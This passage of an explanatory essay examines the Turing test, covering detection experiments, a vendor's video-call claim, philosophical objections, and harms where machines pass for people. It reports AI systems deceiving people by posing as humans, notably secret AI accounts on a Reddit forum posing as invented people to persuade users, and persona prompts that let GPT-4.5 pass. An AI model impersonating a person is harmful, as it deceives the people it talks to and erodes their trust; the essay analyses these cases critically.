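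Human judges, however, beat the classifiers at colours. The classifiers won at word association, but part of that win looks circular, because three of the five machine witnesses chose a word whose numerical representation was close to that of the cue, and the classifiers measured the same sort of distance.

The classifiers' results also depended heavily on their training. When the researchers gave them only as many labelled examples as human judges had received in a separate experiment with feedback (for instance, 16 for conversations and 40 for captions), people did better than the classifiers on captions and colours and equally well on conversations. The classifiers still did better on the other three tasks. Classifiers also did worse against systems that were missing from their training data. They still beat people at captions and word associations, but did slightly worse than people at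 conversations.

ChatGPT, which judged without special training, beat human judges in all three vision tasks and narrowly at word association, but its accuracy on captions was nearly ten points lower than theirs. It judged conversations poorly until the researchers showed it one labelled example.

A classifier can find differences that people miss because some differences show up only across many answers. This seems to be the case in the colour task, where a classifier that received only the colour names, without the pictures, still did better than chance. The researchers suggest that people give a wider spread of unusual answers than machines do. No single answer is suspicious, and a judge who sees 25 of them is unlikely to notice the pattern. The difference in captions must also be fairly subtle, because no single feature that the researchers checked, such as word length, punctuation or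 sentence length, reliably separated people from machines.

If the worry is that machines will deceive people, the human judges' results are the ones that matter, because people can be deceived even when a classifier could detect the machine. But if someone claims that a machine behaves the same as a person, a classifier that distinguishes them 80% of the time refutes the claim. This doesn't show that the machine is less intelligent, since the classifier may be detecting habits of style unrelated to ability.

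People might also learn to notice these differences. Jones and Bergen left practice with feedback for future work, and Zhang and colleagues tried a short version of it. Accuracy rose slightly (from 57.5% to 62% for eye movements), but no improvement was statistically significant. Judges had only a few dozen practice trials, so this is weak evidence that training doesn't work. The researchers also recruited 33 AI experts, who were better than other judges at recognising machine answers but no better at recognising human ones. This is early evidence on whether expertise helps, but these experts were mostly reading finished answers and could not ask questions.

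### Good imitators and good performers

The researchers also compared how well models imitated people with how well they did the tasks themselves, and found very little correlation. They made this comparison mainly for captioning, where standard scores measure how closely a machine's caption matches reference captions written by people. The model GIT had a better captioning score than BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator. Other pairs of models were about equally good at passing for human but had quite different captioning scores.

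Whether a machine answers correctly doesn't determine whether it answers like a person. If people mistake a half-hidden dog for a wolf, a program that also answers "wolf" is wrong but humanlike. GPT-4, by contrast, described a photograph accurately but missed what made it striking to people.

I would not make too much of the lack of correlation between benchmark scores and imitation, since it rests on a small number of captioning models, and Detectron, the best imitator in the object task, also did very well on standard measures of object detection. Still, the captioning results show that a better benchmark score does not guarantee a better imitation, so neither a benchmark nor the imitation game can simply replace the other.

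### A one-minute video call

Text and still images leave out the face, the voice and the timing of a reply. On 1 October 2026, Tavus, a San Francisco company that sells AI video characters, announced the first system to pass what it called a real-time video Turing test. According to Tavus' *Griffin*, 48% of the people who spoke to the system for one minute thought it was a real person. In the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026), *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, reported the count as 26 of 54 participants, compared with 2.4% for the company's previous system under the same procedure.

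These are a vendor's figures for its own product. With 54 participants, the true rate could be from about 35% to 61%. The 2.4% must come from a group of a different size, because one person out of 54 is 1.9% and two are 3.7%. One out of 41 or 42 would fit.

The improvement is still far too large to be due to chance. Almost everyone recognised the old system as a machine, so the participants were not willing to accept just anything with a face as human. ELIZA provides a similar check in Jones and Bergen's experiments.

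Tavus attributes the improvement to a change of design. With most video characters, one program transcribes what the user says, a language model writes a reply, and other programs turn the reply into a voice and a face. Every step adds delay and discards information such as tone. Griffin combines these steps in a single system that takes in video and produces video, so it can keep listening while it talks. According to 张, the system decides more than once a second whether to speak, nod along, interrupt or wait.

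The claim that the machine passed is harder to accept. In this two-party test, 48% is how often people believed the machine was a real caller, not how often it was chosen over a person. We can't conclude much from that figure without knowing how often the same people would believe a real caller. If they accepted real callers 95% of the time, they would be right 73.5% of the time with equal numbers of people and machines, and the machine would clearly fail. If they accepted real callers only 48% of the time, they would be guessing.

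The participants also may not have tried to expose a machine, as judges in Turing's game are asked to do. Tavus says that they made the call "not knowing what it was", and one minute left them little time to start trying. The video test is closer to an unexpected call from a stranger than to Turing's game, so it is relevant to fraud but is a much weaker test of the machine.

Tavus also reports first place on a benchmark it did not design. NVIDIA's *VideoFDB* uses recordings of natural two-person video calls to test how well systems recognise and produce 11 kinds of nonverbal behaviour. For example, a user who looks away and raises their head may still be thinking, so the system should wait. Griffin-Lite, the version Tavus has released to a small group of testers, came close to the human reference score for producing such behaviour, according to 张, but it still responded more slowly than a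 person. A judge comparing it with a real person on the other half of the screen might well notice the delay.

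## Arguments over whether passing shows intelligence

If judges cannot tell a machine from a person, it still takes a further argument to show that the machine is intelligent. Turing gave one in 1950, mostly in reply to the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, and philosophers have disputed it ever since.

### Turing's argument

In a 1949 lecture, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Turing replied the next year that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. Anyone who applied the standard consistently to people would have to doubt that anybody else thinks. In practice, people avoid this argument by following what Turing called "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

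He did not lay out his argument in steps, but a fair reconstruction has three premises and a conclusion:

1. We cannot observe other people's thinking, so we credit them with thought because of how they behave.
2. A machine that does well in the imitation game behaves, in conversation, as a thinking person does.
3. Equal behaviour deserves equal credit, whatever produces it.
4. We should therefore credit the machine with thought.

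People treated conversation as the mark of a thinking being long before Turing. Descartes believed that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this belief with his denial that machines think. Turing's game covers only this language test. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (Pizzochero and Dellaferrera, 2025) credits the philosopher Keith Gunderson with noticing that Descartes also had a second test, whether a machine could act sensibly in every situation that life presents.

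Turing had a demanding sort of conversation in mind. In his example, an examiner questions a witness about a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the witness says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the witness replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call a machine that could keep giving answers like these "an easy contrivance".

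People draw two different conclusions from the argument, and an objection to one may not apply to the other. The strong claim is that anything that passes is intelligent, which requires that it be impossible for an unintelligent machine to pass. The weak claim is that a pass is some evidence of intelligence, which requires only that an intelligent machine be more likely to pass than an unintelligent one. If it is four times as likely, someone who began with even odds that a machine was intelligent should be 80% confident after seeing it pass.

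### The Chinese Room

The best-known attack on the strong claim is the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a response to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate the hamburger, most people would say no, even though the story doesn't mention it. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that could give the same answer, and some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

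Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out when certain others come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the symbols coming in are stories and questions, or that the ones he hands out are answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Since he does everything a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

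Many AI researchers gave what Searle calls the systems reply. They argued that the man is only one part of a larger system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and symbols and do all the work in his head. The man would then be the whole system, but he would still know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle", not what the symbols mean.

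John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, was not persuaded by Searle's argument. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), he called the man in Searle's thought experiment Mr. Hyde and the process running in the man's head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does if certain other conditions for understanding are met.

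McCarthy's version exposes a gap in Searle's answer. Searle moves from "the man doesn't understand" to "nothing going on in the man understands", which is the point in dispute. But Searle can fairly object that the main reason for thinking the system understands is that its answers are as good as a native speaker's, and whether good answers are enough is what he was asking. The thought experiment therefore comes down to conflicting intuitions about whether a process can understand something that the person carrying it out does not.

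If Searle is right that no program can produce understanding by itself, then passing the test is not even weak evidence that a language model understands, because the model is a program running on a computer. But his argument concerns understanding, not ability, and the room in his thought experiment does give correct answers to questions about hamburgers. Someone who uses "intelligent" to mean good at working things out can accept everything Searle says and still treat a pass as evidence of intelligence.

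### A machine that looks up its replies

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), attacked the premise that equal behaviour deserves equal credit whatever produces it. He imagined a team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's remarks are all sensible. The list is finite because a person can type only so much in an hour. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. To make the replies consistent, the programmers might write them all as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

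Block's machine would have a sensible answer to anything, yet he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until someone finds out how he does it.

Block claims only that some ways of producing sensible behaviour rule out intelligence, not that a machine has to work like a human brain to be intelligent. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent if they thought by quite different methods but contributed to our journals and made movies we enjoyed.

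The obvious objection to Block's machine is that nobody could build it, because it would have to store too many conversations. Block himself cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

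A smaller design would store one reply to each thing the judge might say, so that only the judge's 50 sentences multiply the possibilities. It would still need 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Even a five-minute game in which the judge typed four sentences would need 10⁶⁰ branches, and the Earth has only about 10⁵⁰ atoms.

*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, reports a more careful calculation based on the physical limits on storing and moving information. It shows that a machine relying on memory alone could keep passing the test for no more than a few seconds. *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024) describes another of Shieber's estimates, in which even a machine with a memory as large as the known universe could keep passing for less than a minute.

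Block replies that the machine doesn't have to be buildable. He is attacking the definition of intelligence as the ability to respond sensibly to anything, and he is right that one conceivable exception is enough to refute a definition. But a test can be reliable even if we can imagine it going wrong. A fingerprint match is good evidence of identity, although it is logically possible for two people to have the same fingerprints. Block's machine refutes the definition, but Shieber's calculation shows why it doesn't threaten the weaker claim that passing the test is good evidence of intelligence.

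Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes that Block's example refutes the definition. He argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner workings, shows it to be unintelligent. Turing also expected that a machine unable to learn would reveal itself. In a 1951 lecture quoted by Gonçalves, he said that such a machine would keep making the same sort of mistake and could not be argued out of it. Block's programmers prevent this, at least for the hour the test lasts, by listing only sensible conversations.

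Language models cannot work by storing a reply for every possible conversation. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, or about 4 × 10¹¹, far too few to store the 10⁶⁰ branches of a short Turing test, so it has to compose replies to remarks that nobody anticipated.

Block also describes a more realistic machine that would combine a modest number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. It would only have to do as well as most people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble. The argument from size doesn't rule out this machine. Five minutes of small talk covers few topics, and most of the questions may have appeared many times in a model's training text.

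### Seagulls and breakfast cereals

The psychologist Robert French accepts that a machine that passes the test is intelligent, but he objects that the test is far too hard. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he describes an island where seagulls are the only flying animals. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot distinguish it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes this Seagull Test certainly flies, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail, and perhaps only a seagull from that island could pass. French argues that the Turing Test similarly detects human intelligence from a particular culture, not intelligence in general.

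French thought that a judge could expose any machine by asking "subcognitive" questions, his term for questions that draw on the unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. The judge might ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, dry leaves as a hiding place, or a radio as a musical instrument. "Flugblogs" sounds awful, presumably because it calls up words like "ugly" and "blob", but "Flugly", which starts with the same syllable, would make a rather sweet name for a teddy bear. The judge puts 50 to 100 such questions to a group of people beforehand, then picks as the human whichever witness comes closer to their average answers. French could see no way for a machine to match those averages without living a human life.

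Robert French wrote in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000) that no computer without human experience of the world could pass a rigorous test. The computer scientist Peter Turney disagreed, arguing in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions* (2001) that a computer with no body could use statistics from a very large collection of text to answer questions meant to test for such experience.

The later experiments mostly favour Turney. Language models have never been hidden in a pile of leaves, but they can draw on what people have written about it. Questions about human experience were among the least useful that judges asked in Jones and Bergen's study. In Zhang and colleagues' word association task, judges identified the best system's answers as human about as often as they did people's answers.

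Those games don't refute French's prediction, though, because nobody in them used his method. His judge works more like the classifiers in the imitation study than like a person having a chat. Those classifiers found patterns across many answers that human judges missed. A judge with enough data might still catch today's models, but by French's reasoning that would prove only that they are not human.

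His objection therefore doesn't refute either the strong or the weak claim, because it concerns failing the test. If nearly everything nonhuman fails, including some intelligent things, the test is little help for studying intelligence in general. The test also doesn't measure degrees of intelligence, such as those between a sparrow, a dog and an eight-year-old child.

### Judges who are too easy to fool

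Another objection is that a machine may pass because the judge fails to notice that it does not behave as a thinking person does. Jones and Bergen cite Gunderson and the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford for this objection. In *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), Hayes and Ford say that when a machine passes, either it is intelligent or the judge was not clever enough to ask the right questions. We could tell which only if we knew the right questions, and to know those we would need the account of intelligence that Turing hoped to do without.

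They illustrate this with the man-woman version of the game. Research on language had found that American women use more colour words than men, and distinguish crimson from scarlet where a man would say "red". A judge who knows this is harder to fool. Researchers could always find another clue, so no result is final, because a better judge might come along.

Block makes the same complaint and adds that judges might also fail an intelligent machine because its "machinish" style gives it away. Some judges in the Loebner Prize contest took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative paragraphs.

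The 2026 experiments allow a more exact answer than was possible in 1995. The judges usually caught ELIZA, so they did not accept just any witness as human. But they seldom questioned witnesses as Turing's examiner did. They tested knowledge or reasoning in just 12% of the five-minute games, and the reasons they gave were mostly about style. They also took ignorance as a sign of being human, and tended to be right, so a witness could gain by knowing less. A pass in these games is still some evidence of intelligence, but much weaker evidence than a pass after an hour of questions about sonnets would be.

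The results for human witnesses are another reason to be cautious about treating a pass as evidence of intelligence. Hayes and Ford pointed out that the judge has to call one of the two witnesses a machine, so many people must fail. Judges usually chose GPT-4.5 with its persona prompt as the human over the real person. That doesn't mean these people were less intelligent than those who won, so the judges were evidently comparing the witnesses on something other than intelligence.

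Jones and Bergen argue that the Turing test has increasingly come to measure humanlikeness, even though its rules have not changed. In Turing's day, a lack of intelligence was the biggest obstacle to a machine's seeming human, so a test of humanlikeness could also serve as a test of intelligence. Machines are now capable enough that other differences stand out, such as tone, humour and knowing too much.

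Their own figures support this. Instructions about slang and shyness doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but they are unlikely to have doubled its intelligence. Still, the same instructions would not help ELIZA. Only a capable model can play a part convincingly while a stranger asks whatever they like, and the weak claim requires no more than that.

The test may be worth running even if it provides little evidence of intelligence. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), an earlier report on an online version of the test, doubts that it can settle whether a machine is intelligent. The paper still recommends it for tracking how well models pass for people and for learning what people think being human is like.

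Hayes and Ford thought the competition rewarded "an artificial con artist", citing a Loebner winner that made deliberate typing mistakes and then backspaced to correct them at human speed. They also complained that the game could detect only complete success, not partial progress. The later conversation experiments weaken that complaint, because their win rates differ clearly between models and prompts.

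### How clever is an average person?

If the test measures humanlikeness, it matters which humans the machine has to be like. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, argues that Turing was interested in average intelligence, not the exceptional kind that we usually praise. Average people make mistakes, so a machine has to make the kinds of mistakes they typically make. For example, nobody spells perfectly, but people misspell words in typical ways.

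Kabbach applies the same idea to the judge. Turing's "average interrogator" is a statistical abstraction rather than a particular ordinary person. It combines the verdicts of many people who each have their own idea of what is normal, and those ideas depend on time and place. The human witnesses also don't behave quite naturally, because people who know that they have to seem human start to act as they think a normal person should.

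He concludes that models such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass because their makers want correct answers, and he asks who needs machines that make mistakes. He calls such models "artificial smartness" rather than artificial intelligence in Turing's sense. He allows that someone could train them to make normal mistakes, but he considers finding out what those mistakes are a serious scientific challenge.

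It turned out to be easier than that, at least for short games, where a persona prompt was enough. But the results fit his diagnosis better than his forecast. GPT-4.5 did poorly until someone told it to be less polished, and mistakes alone did not help GPT-4-Turbo, which Temtsin and colleagues had told to combine grammatical errors with formal language.

If Kabbach is right about what the test targets, a pass could show at most that a machine has reached an average level in whatever the judges tested. To pass, a machine far above that level would have to hide its greater ability.

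### The call to retire the test

In October 2025, researchers from several fields met at the Royal Society in London to mark the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper. According to *Why It's Time to Sunset the Turing Test*, in Communications of the ACM, they agreed that the test had outlived its usefulness. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated human intelligence, "because it's incredibly easy to fool people". Alan Kay, a pioneer of personal computing, recalled Joseph Weizenbaum's shock that brief exposure to his chatbot ELIZA could produce delusional thinking in normal people. Kay suggested that papers should have a half-life, and that the one for Turing's paper should be fairly short.

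The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called language models "deeply flawed imitators" that exploit the ELIZA effect. He worried that society is betting enormous sums on human-level AI arriving soon, partly because these models arguably pass the test. Sarah Dillon, a professor at Cambridge, said that passing proves only that a machine can imitate some of a person's intellectual operations. She counted seven different imitation games in Turing's paper and doubted that he meant any of them as a lasting test. Turing's student Robin Gandy remembered the paper as propaganda for taking computers seriously. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence (1950)* records Gandy's recollection that Turing read parts of it aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle".

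Hall and Kay's argument relies heavily on ELIZA, which is weaker evidence than it looks. Its first users were not trying to expose it, and most of Jones and Bergen's judges, who were trying to, did expose it. Marcus has a better case, because a few minutes of convincing chat are a poor reason to expect human-level AI soon, and the weak claim is consistent with that.

Dillon also said that the test is irrelevant because language models are "just sequence prediction machines". This is Block's kind of objection, since it appeals to how the machine works rather than what it does. But "predicting the next word" describes a model's task, which can be done in better or worse ways. Predicting the next line of an argument might require only a memory of similar arguments, or it might require following the argument itself.

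### Gonçalves's defence

A month later, Bernardo Gonçalves, who has written a book about Turing's argument, published a reply, *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025). It answers six common criticisms of the test, which Gonçalves blames largely on Weizenbaum. Weizenbaum called ELIZA a "striking form of Turing's test", and Gonçalves thinks this turned a question about whether machines could learn into one about whether people are easy to fool. He says a close reading of the 1950 paper refutes four of the criticisms, and he rejects the other two mainly on historical and political grounds.

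Gonçalves answers the charge that the test encourages fooling people by arguing that Turing wanted a machine that had learned from experience. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to produce a planned result would be "a gross form of cheating". Gonçalves infers that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass.

That reading oversimplifies Turing's 1950 paper, in which he describes the machine that gets its sums wrong on purpose as "programmed for playing the game". Requiring a machine to pass without special tricks would also call the 2026 pass into question. Gonçalves wrote in a 2024 paper that language models can pass without them, but GPT-4.5 needed a persona that experimenters had written and selected for the purpose.

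Hall says Turing overestimated people, but Gonçalves shows that Turing knew about the ELIZA effect long before it had a name. In a 1948 report, Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. He still chose ordinary judges. Gonçalves thinks this was partly because experts have the opposite bias and stop seeing intelligence in anything they can explain, and partly because Turing wanted to detect a change in ordinary people's opinion. Turing's awareness of the effect doesn't make ordinary judges any more reliable.

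The third criticism is that the test is a poor benchmark, and Gonçalves mostly agrees with the critics about the facts. McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, took Turing's idea as a definition of the problem and never planned to run the game. Minsky urged Hugh Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". Gonçalves concludes that Turing's game was a thought experiment about what computers could become, and that people who fault its design, as Hayes and Ford did, are criticizing something Turing never proposed.

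Some critics find the paper unserious or contradictory because of features such as Dillon's seven games. Gonçalves sees the variations as concessions to Turing's opponents. Turing had been happy to use chess as a test, but he switched to language after Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who considered language the hallmark of thought, objected in 1949. Jefferson had also imagined placing a mechanical turtle beside a real one, expecting the real one to expose it. Gonçalves thinks the woman who helps the judge in Turing's first game is an answer to this. If Gonçalves is right, Turing chose conversation to satisfy sceptics, which makes it awkward for later sceptics to dismiss it as too easy.

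The fifth criticism is that imitation is a harmful goal because machines that substitute for workers take away their bargaining power, while machines that "augment" workers do not. Gonçalves finds this distinction vague. A nineteenth-century knitting frame, for example, augmented its operator but displaced several other workers. He blames an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation, not Turing's 1950 paper. This may be a good defence of Turing, but it is irrelevant to whether passing the test shows intelligence.

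The last criticism, that passing has taught us nothing about AI, does bear on whether passing shows intelligence. Gonçalves names two discoveries. The first is that learning machines improve in characteristic ways once they have enough data and computing power, as Turing had guessed they might. The second is that a machine can master human language by learning from patterns of use, without handwritten rules. Both are important, but researchers could have discovered them without anyone playing the imitation game.

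He also suspects that critics are showing the "AI effect", the habit of deciding, once a machine can do a task, that the task never needed intelligence. He asks who would have said, before language models, that using language takes no intelligence.

Hayes and Ford described the same habit thirty years earlier. European scholars were astonished that Pascal's calculator could do arithmetic, and skill at mental calculation still counted as intellectual talent during the Second World War. But people sometimes have good reason to change their minds about a task. In a 2024 essay in *Science* on the Turing Test and shifting conceptions of intelligence, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell compares fluent conversation with chess. Many people had expected that beating the best chess players would take something like general human intelligence, and they learned they were wrong when a machine did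 it without any.

If critics are only moving the goalposts, they will dismiss any success. If conversation is like chess, a skill machines can master without broader intelligence, then machines that talk well should be surprisingly bad at other things that people who talk well can do. More rounds of the imitation game can't show which explanation is right, because the game tests only conversation.

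### Looking inside the machine

In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that any behavioural test, including the benchmarks that AI companies advertise, has hard limits on what it can show. He cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He wants researchers to stop chasing high scores and investigate the mechanisms behind the behaviour.

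*The flawed Turing test*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, uses the same law against the imitation game. Its example is an inspector who checks the general education of a class of 14-year-olds by asking about the French Revolution and prime numbers. Good answers are reassuring if the inspector could have asked about anything, but much less so if the school knew which subjects would come up and taught nothing else. Similarly, a machine that passes the test gives better evidence of intelligence if its makers didn't tune it to pass. This makes the weak claim less convincing but doesn't refute it, and it gives a reason for Gonçalves's condition that doesn't depend on what Turing meant.

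Turing might have answered that we credit other people with thought without inspecting their brains. But we know that their brains are much like our own and that they learned to talk much as we did. That knowledge supports the polite convention of assuming that people who talk sensibly are thinking. A language model learned to produce sentences in a very different way, so it may be reasonable to ask more of it than of a stranger.

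Block said that his lookup machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he could say little about what this richness is. He suspected that it involves general principles of learning and problem solving. Evidence about a model's internal mechanisms could show whether it had worked out an answer or recalled something close to it, which would largely meet Block's objection. It would not meet Searle's, because he thinks that no program is enough for understanding, however rich its processing.

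## Harms observed where machines pass for people

A machine that people mistake for a person gives its operator a way to deceive them, whatever passing the Turing test shows about intelligence. Critics of humanlike AI also worry about people who know they are talking to a machine but still grow attached to it or follow its bad advice. Better ways of telling humans from machines would help against deception, but it is much less clear that they would help people who already know.

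### Counterfeit people

In a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the best-known case against machines that pass for people. He called them "counterfeit people" and wanted the law to ban making them and passing them along, much as it does with counterfeit money.

Dennett wrote that machines passing for people would do enormous damage to trust even if people learned reliable ways of exposing them. Forged banknotes similarly harm more than the people left holding them, because widespread forgery makes people suspicious of genuine notes. Democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, he argued, and machines that hold our attention and play on our fears could talk us into policies that leave us open to more manipulation. People might also stop paying attention altogether, which he thought would make them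 just as easy to control.

He proposed a hidden mark, like the pattern that protects most of the world's currencies, and "horrific penalties" for anyone who disabled it. Phone and computer makers would install software to detect the mark and warn the user.

Some readers of the Daily Nous post thought that Dennett had contradicted himself. He had argued for decades that we should credit a system with beliefs to the extent that doing so helps us predict its behaviour, and by that standard it seems we couldn't call a chatbot a fake. Others replied that he never equated having beliefs with being a person. Their argument is stronger, because a chatbot could have beliefs and still be a fake person, just as a con man has beliefs and is still responsible for his deception.

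Jones and Bergen use Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" in discussing their own results. They warn that simulated company might displace real relationships, as social media has already done to some extent, and that relying on it could give whoever runs the machines influence over users' opinions. They also extend the comparison with counterfeit money beyond the loss of trust, suggesting that easily available imitations of human contact might lower the value of real contact.

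Their experiments offer some support for the worry about trust. When GPT-4.5 used its persona, judges judged the real person to be the machine in 73% of games. This mistake does the person no harm in an experiment, but elsewhere a stranger who needs help might be taken for a machine and get no answer.

The documented cases are on a far smaller scale than Dennett forecast when he called counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

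### Fraud and covert persuasion

In one of the clearest cases, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts for months on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. The forum's moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people, including a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to guess the age, sex and politics of the person they were trying to persuade.

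In a draft paper, the researchers reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as a human baseline. This figure deserves caution because the comparison with human writers was not randomised, and the researchers decided not to publish after the forum's users objected. The draft also reported that no user had said they suspected the comments came from an AI, which bears more directly on the Turing Test. The users argue for fun and look for weak points, but nobody had told them that an AI was writing some of the comments.

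Criminals have imitated people to seek money and access. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated fakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. The employee had been suspicious of an earlier email but was reassured by the familiar faces and voices on the call. In July 2025, a State Department cable warned that someone had used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state. The impostor had contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. American officials said the attempts had failed.

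Unlike the judge in Turing's game, the victims in the Arup and Rubio cases needed to know whether they were dealing with a particular person. Proof that the caller was human would not have settled this, since a gifted human mimic could have tried the same trick. Fraudsters posed as lovers, bankers and relatives long before language models existed, and all of them would pass a check that proves only that someone is human.

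AI lowers the cost of deceiving people, because a program can run thousands of convincing conversations at a time while a person can keep up only a few. UC San Diego quotes Bergen as saying that many people would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, votes or sales, and Jones as saying that it is easy to prompt a model to be indistinguishable from a human. Neither was describing a known crime. Their experiments measured whether judges believed a witness was human, which doesn't show that the judges would have given it their bank details.

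The experiments probably understate the danger in another respect, because the judges knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and were trying to identify it. Someone answering an ordinary message gets no such warning. Jones and Bergen think the worst harms are likely where people don't realise they are dealing with an AI. They also found no group consistently better at spotting one, so warning only the old or the inexperienced would miss most of the people at risk.

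Counting reported cases will not show how large the problem is, because a victim who never learns that a machine wrote the messages can report the fraud but not that AI was involved. The most successful imitations are therefore the most likely to be missing from the figures.

### Companions and loneliness

Many people knowingly talk to machines for company. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) estimates that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with language models such as ChatGPT.

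The habit may be even more common among young people. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on an online survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, conducted by the polling company Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab. Of those surveyed, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice.

In most countries, young people were more likely to rate the quality of their AI companionship as medium than as high or low, though almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated it high, compared with 12% in Poland. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship had an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had a close human friend.

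Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. This could happen even if the AI had no effect on loneliness, because lonely people may be more likely to try it. For example, suppose that 300 of every 1,000 young people are lonely, and that 150 of them try an AI companion for that reason, along with 180 of the other 700. A third of the whole group would then be users, as in the survey, and 45% of those 330 users would be lonely, compared with 22% of the 670 non-users.

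A third factor could also cause both loneliness and AI companionship. Gallup's researchers found that young people with no friendships of any kind were particularly likely to lack a trusted adult outside the family. They might well be both lonelier and more inclined to confide in a chatbot. Loneliness was also more common among respondents who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends, so the pattern is not limited to chatbots. The researchers say they cannot determine from their findings whether loneliness leads to AI companionship, the reverse, or neither.

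*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), published in *Psychological Science*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. A survey that questions people once can't show whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, so this design is better suited to the question. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, the results indicate that lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, and that using them may then deepen the loneliness.

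The study doesn't establish that chatbots make people lonelier, although the much less careful headline of The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) says that talking to one "will just make you lonelier". Participants chose how much to use chatbots, and a divorce, for example, might lead someone to use them more this month and feel lonelier for the rest of the year. The researchers tracked major life events, which helps, but they could only account for the events they asked about.

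By contrast, Moen (2026), in *do ai companions make loneliness worse?*, reports that in shorter experiments, brief conversations with companion chatbots left people feeling less lonely, and conversations with humans helped about as much. The review appears on an app maker's website, so it is not a disinterested source, but it also includes the unfavourable results of the 12-month study.

Both findings can be right. If a chatbot makes a lonely evening easier, its user has less reason to phone a friend, and a year of fewer calls could leave that person more isolated. Jones and Bergen fear this displacement. Gallup's respondents generally used digital friendships to add to their in-person friendships, not replace them, but we can't tell from the survey whether the same is true of AI companions.

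Stanford University researchers analysed conversations from more than 1,000 existing users of Character.AI, which lets people design characters and talk to them. According to PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026), users with few social ties who made virtual friends had a poor sense of well-being. People with few social ties tend to be worse off anyway, so this is weak evidence about the chatbot's effect. The 12-month study remains the best reason to think that companions can make loneliness worse. A better test would randomly assign people to use a companion or not for many months.

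### The lawsuits against OpenAI

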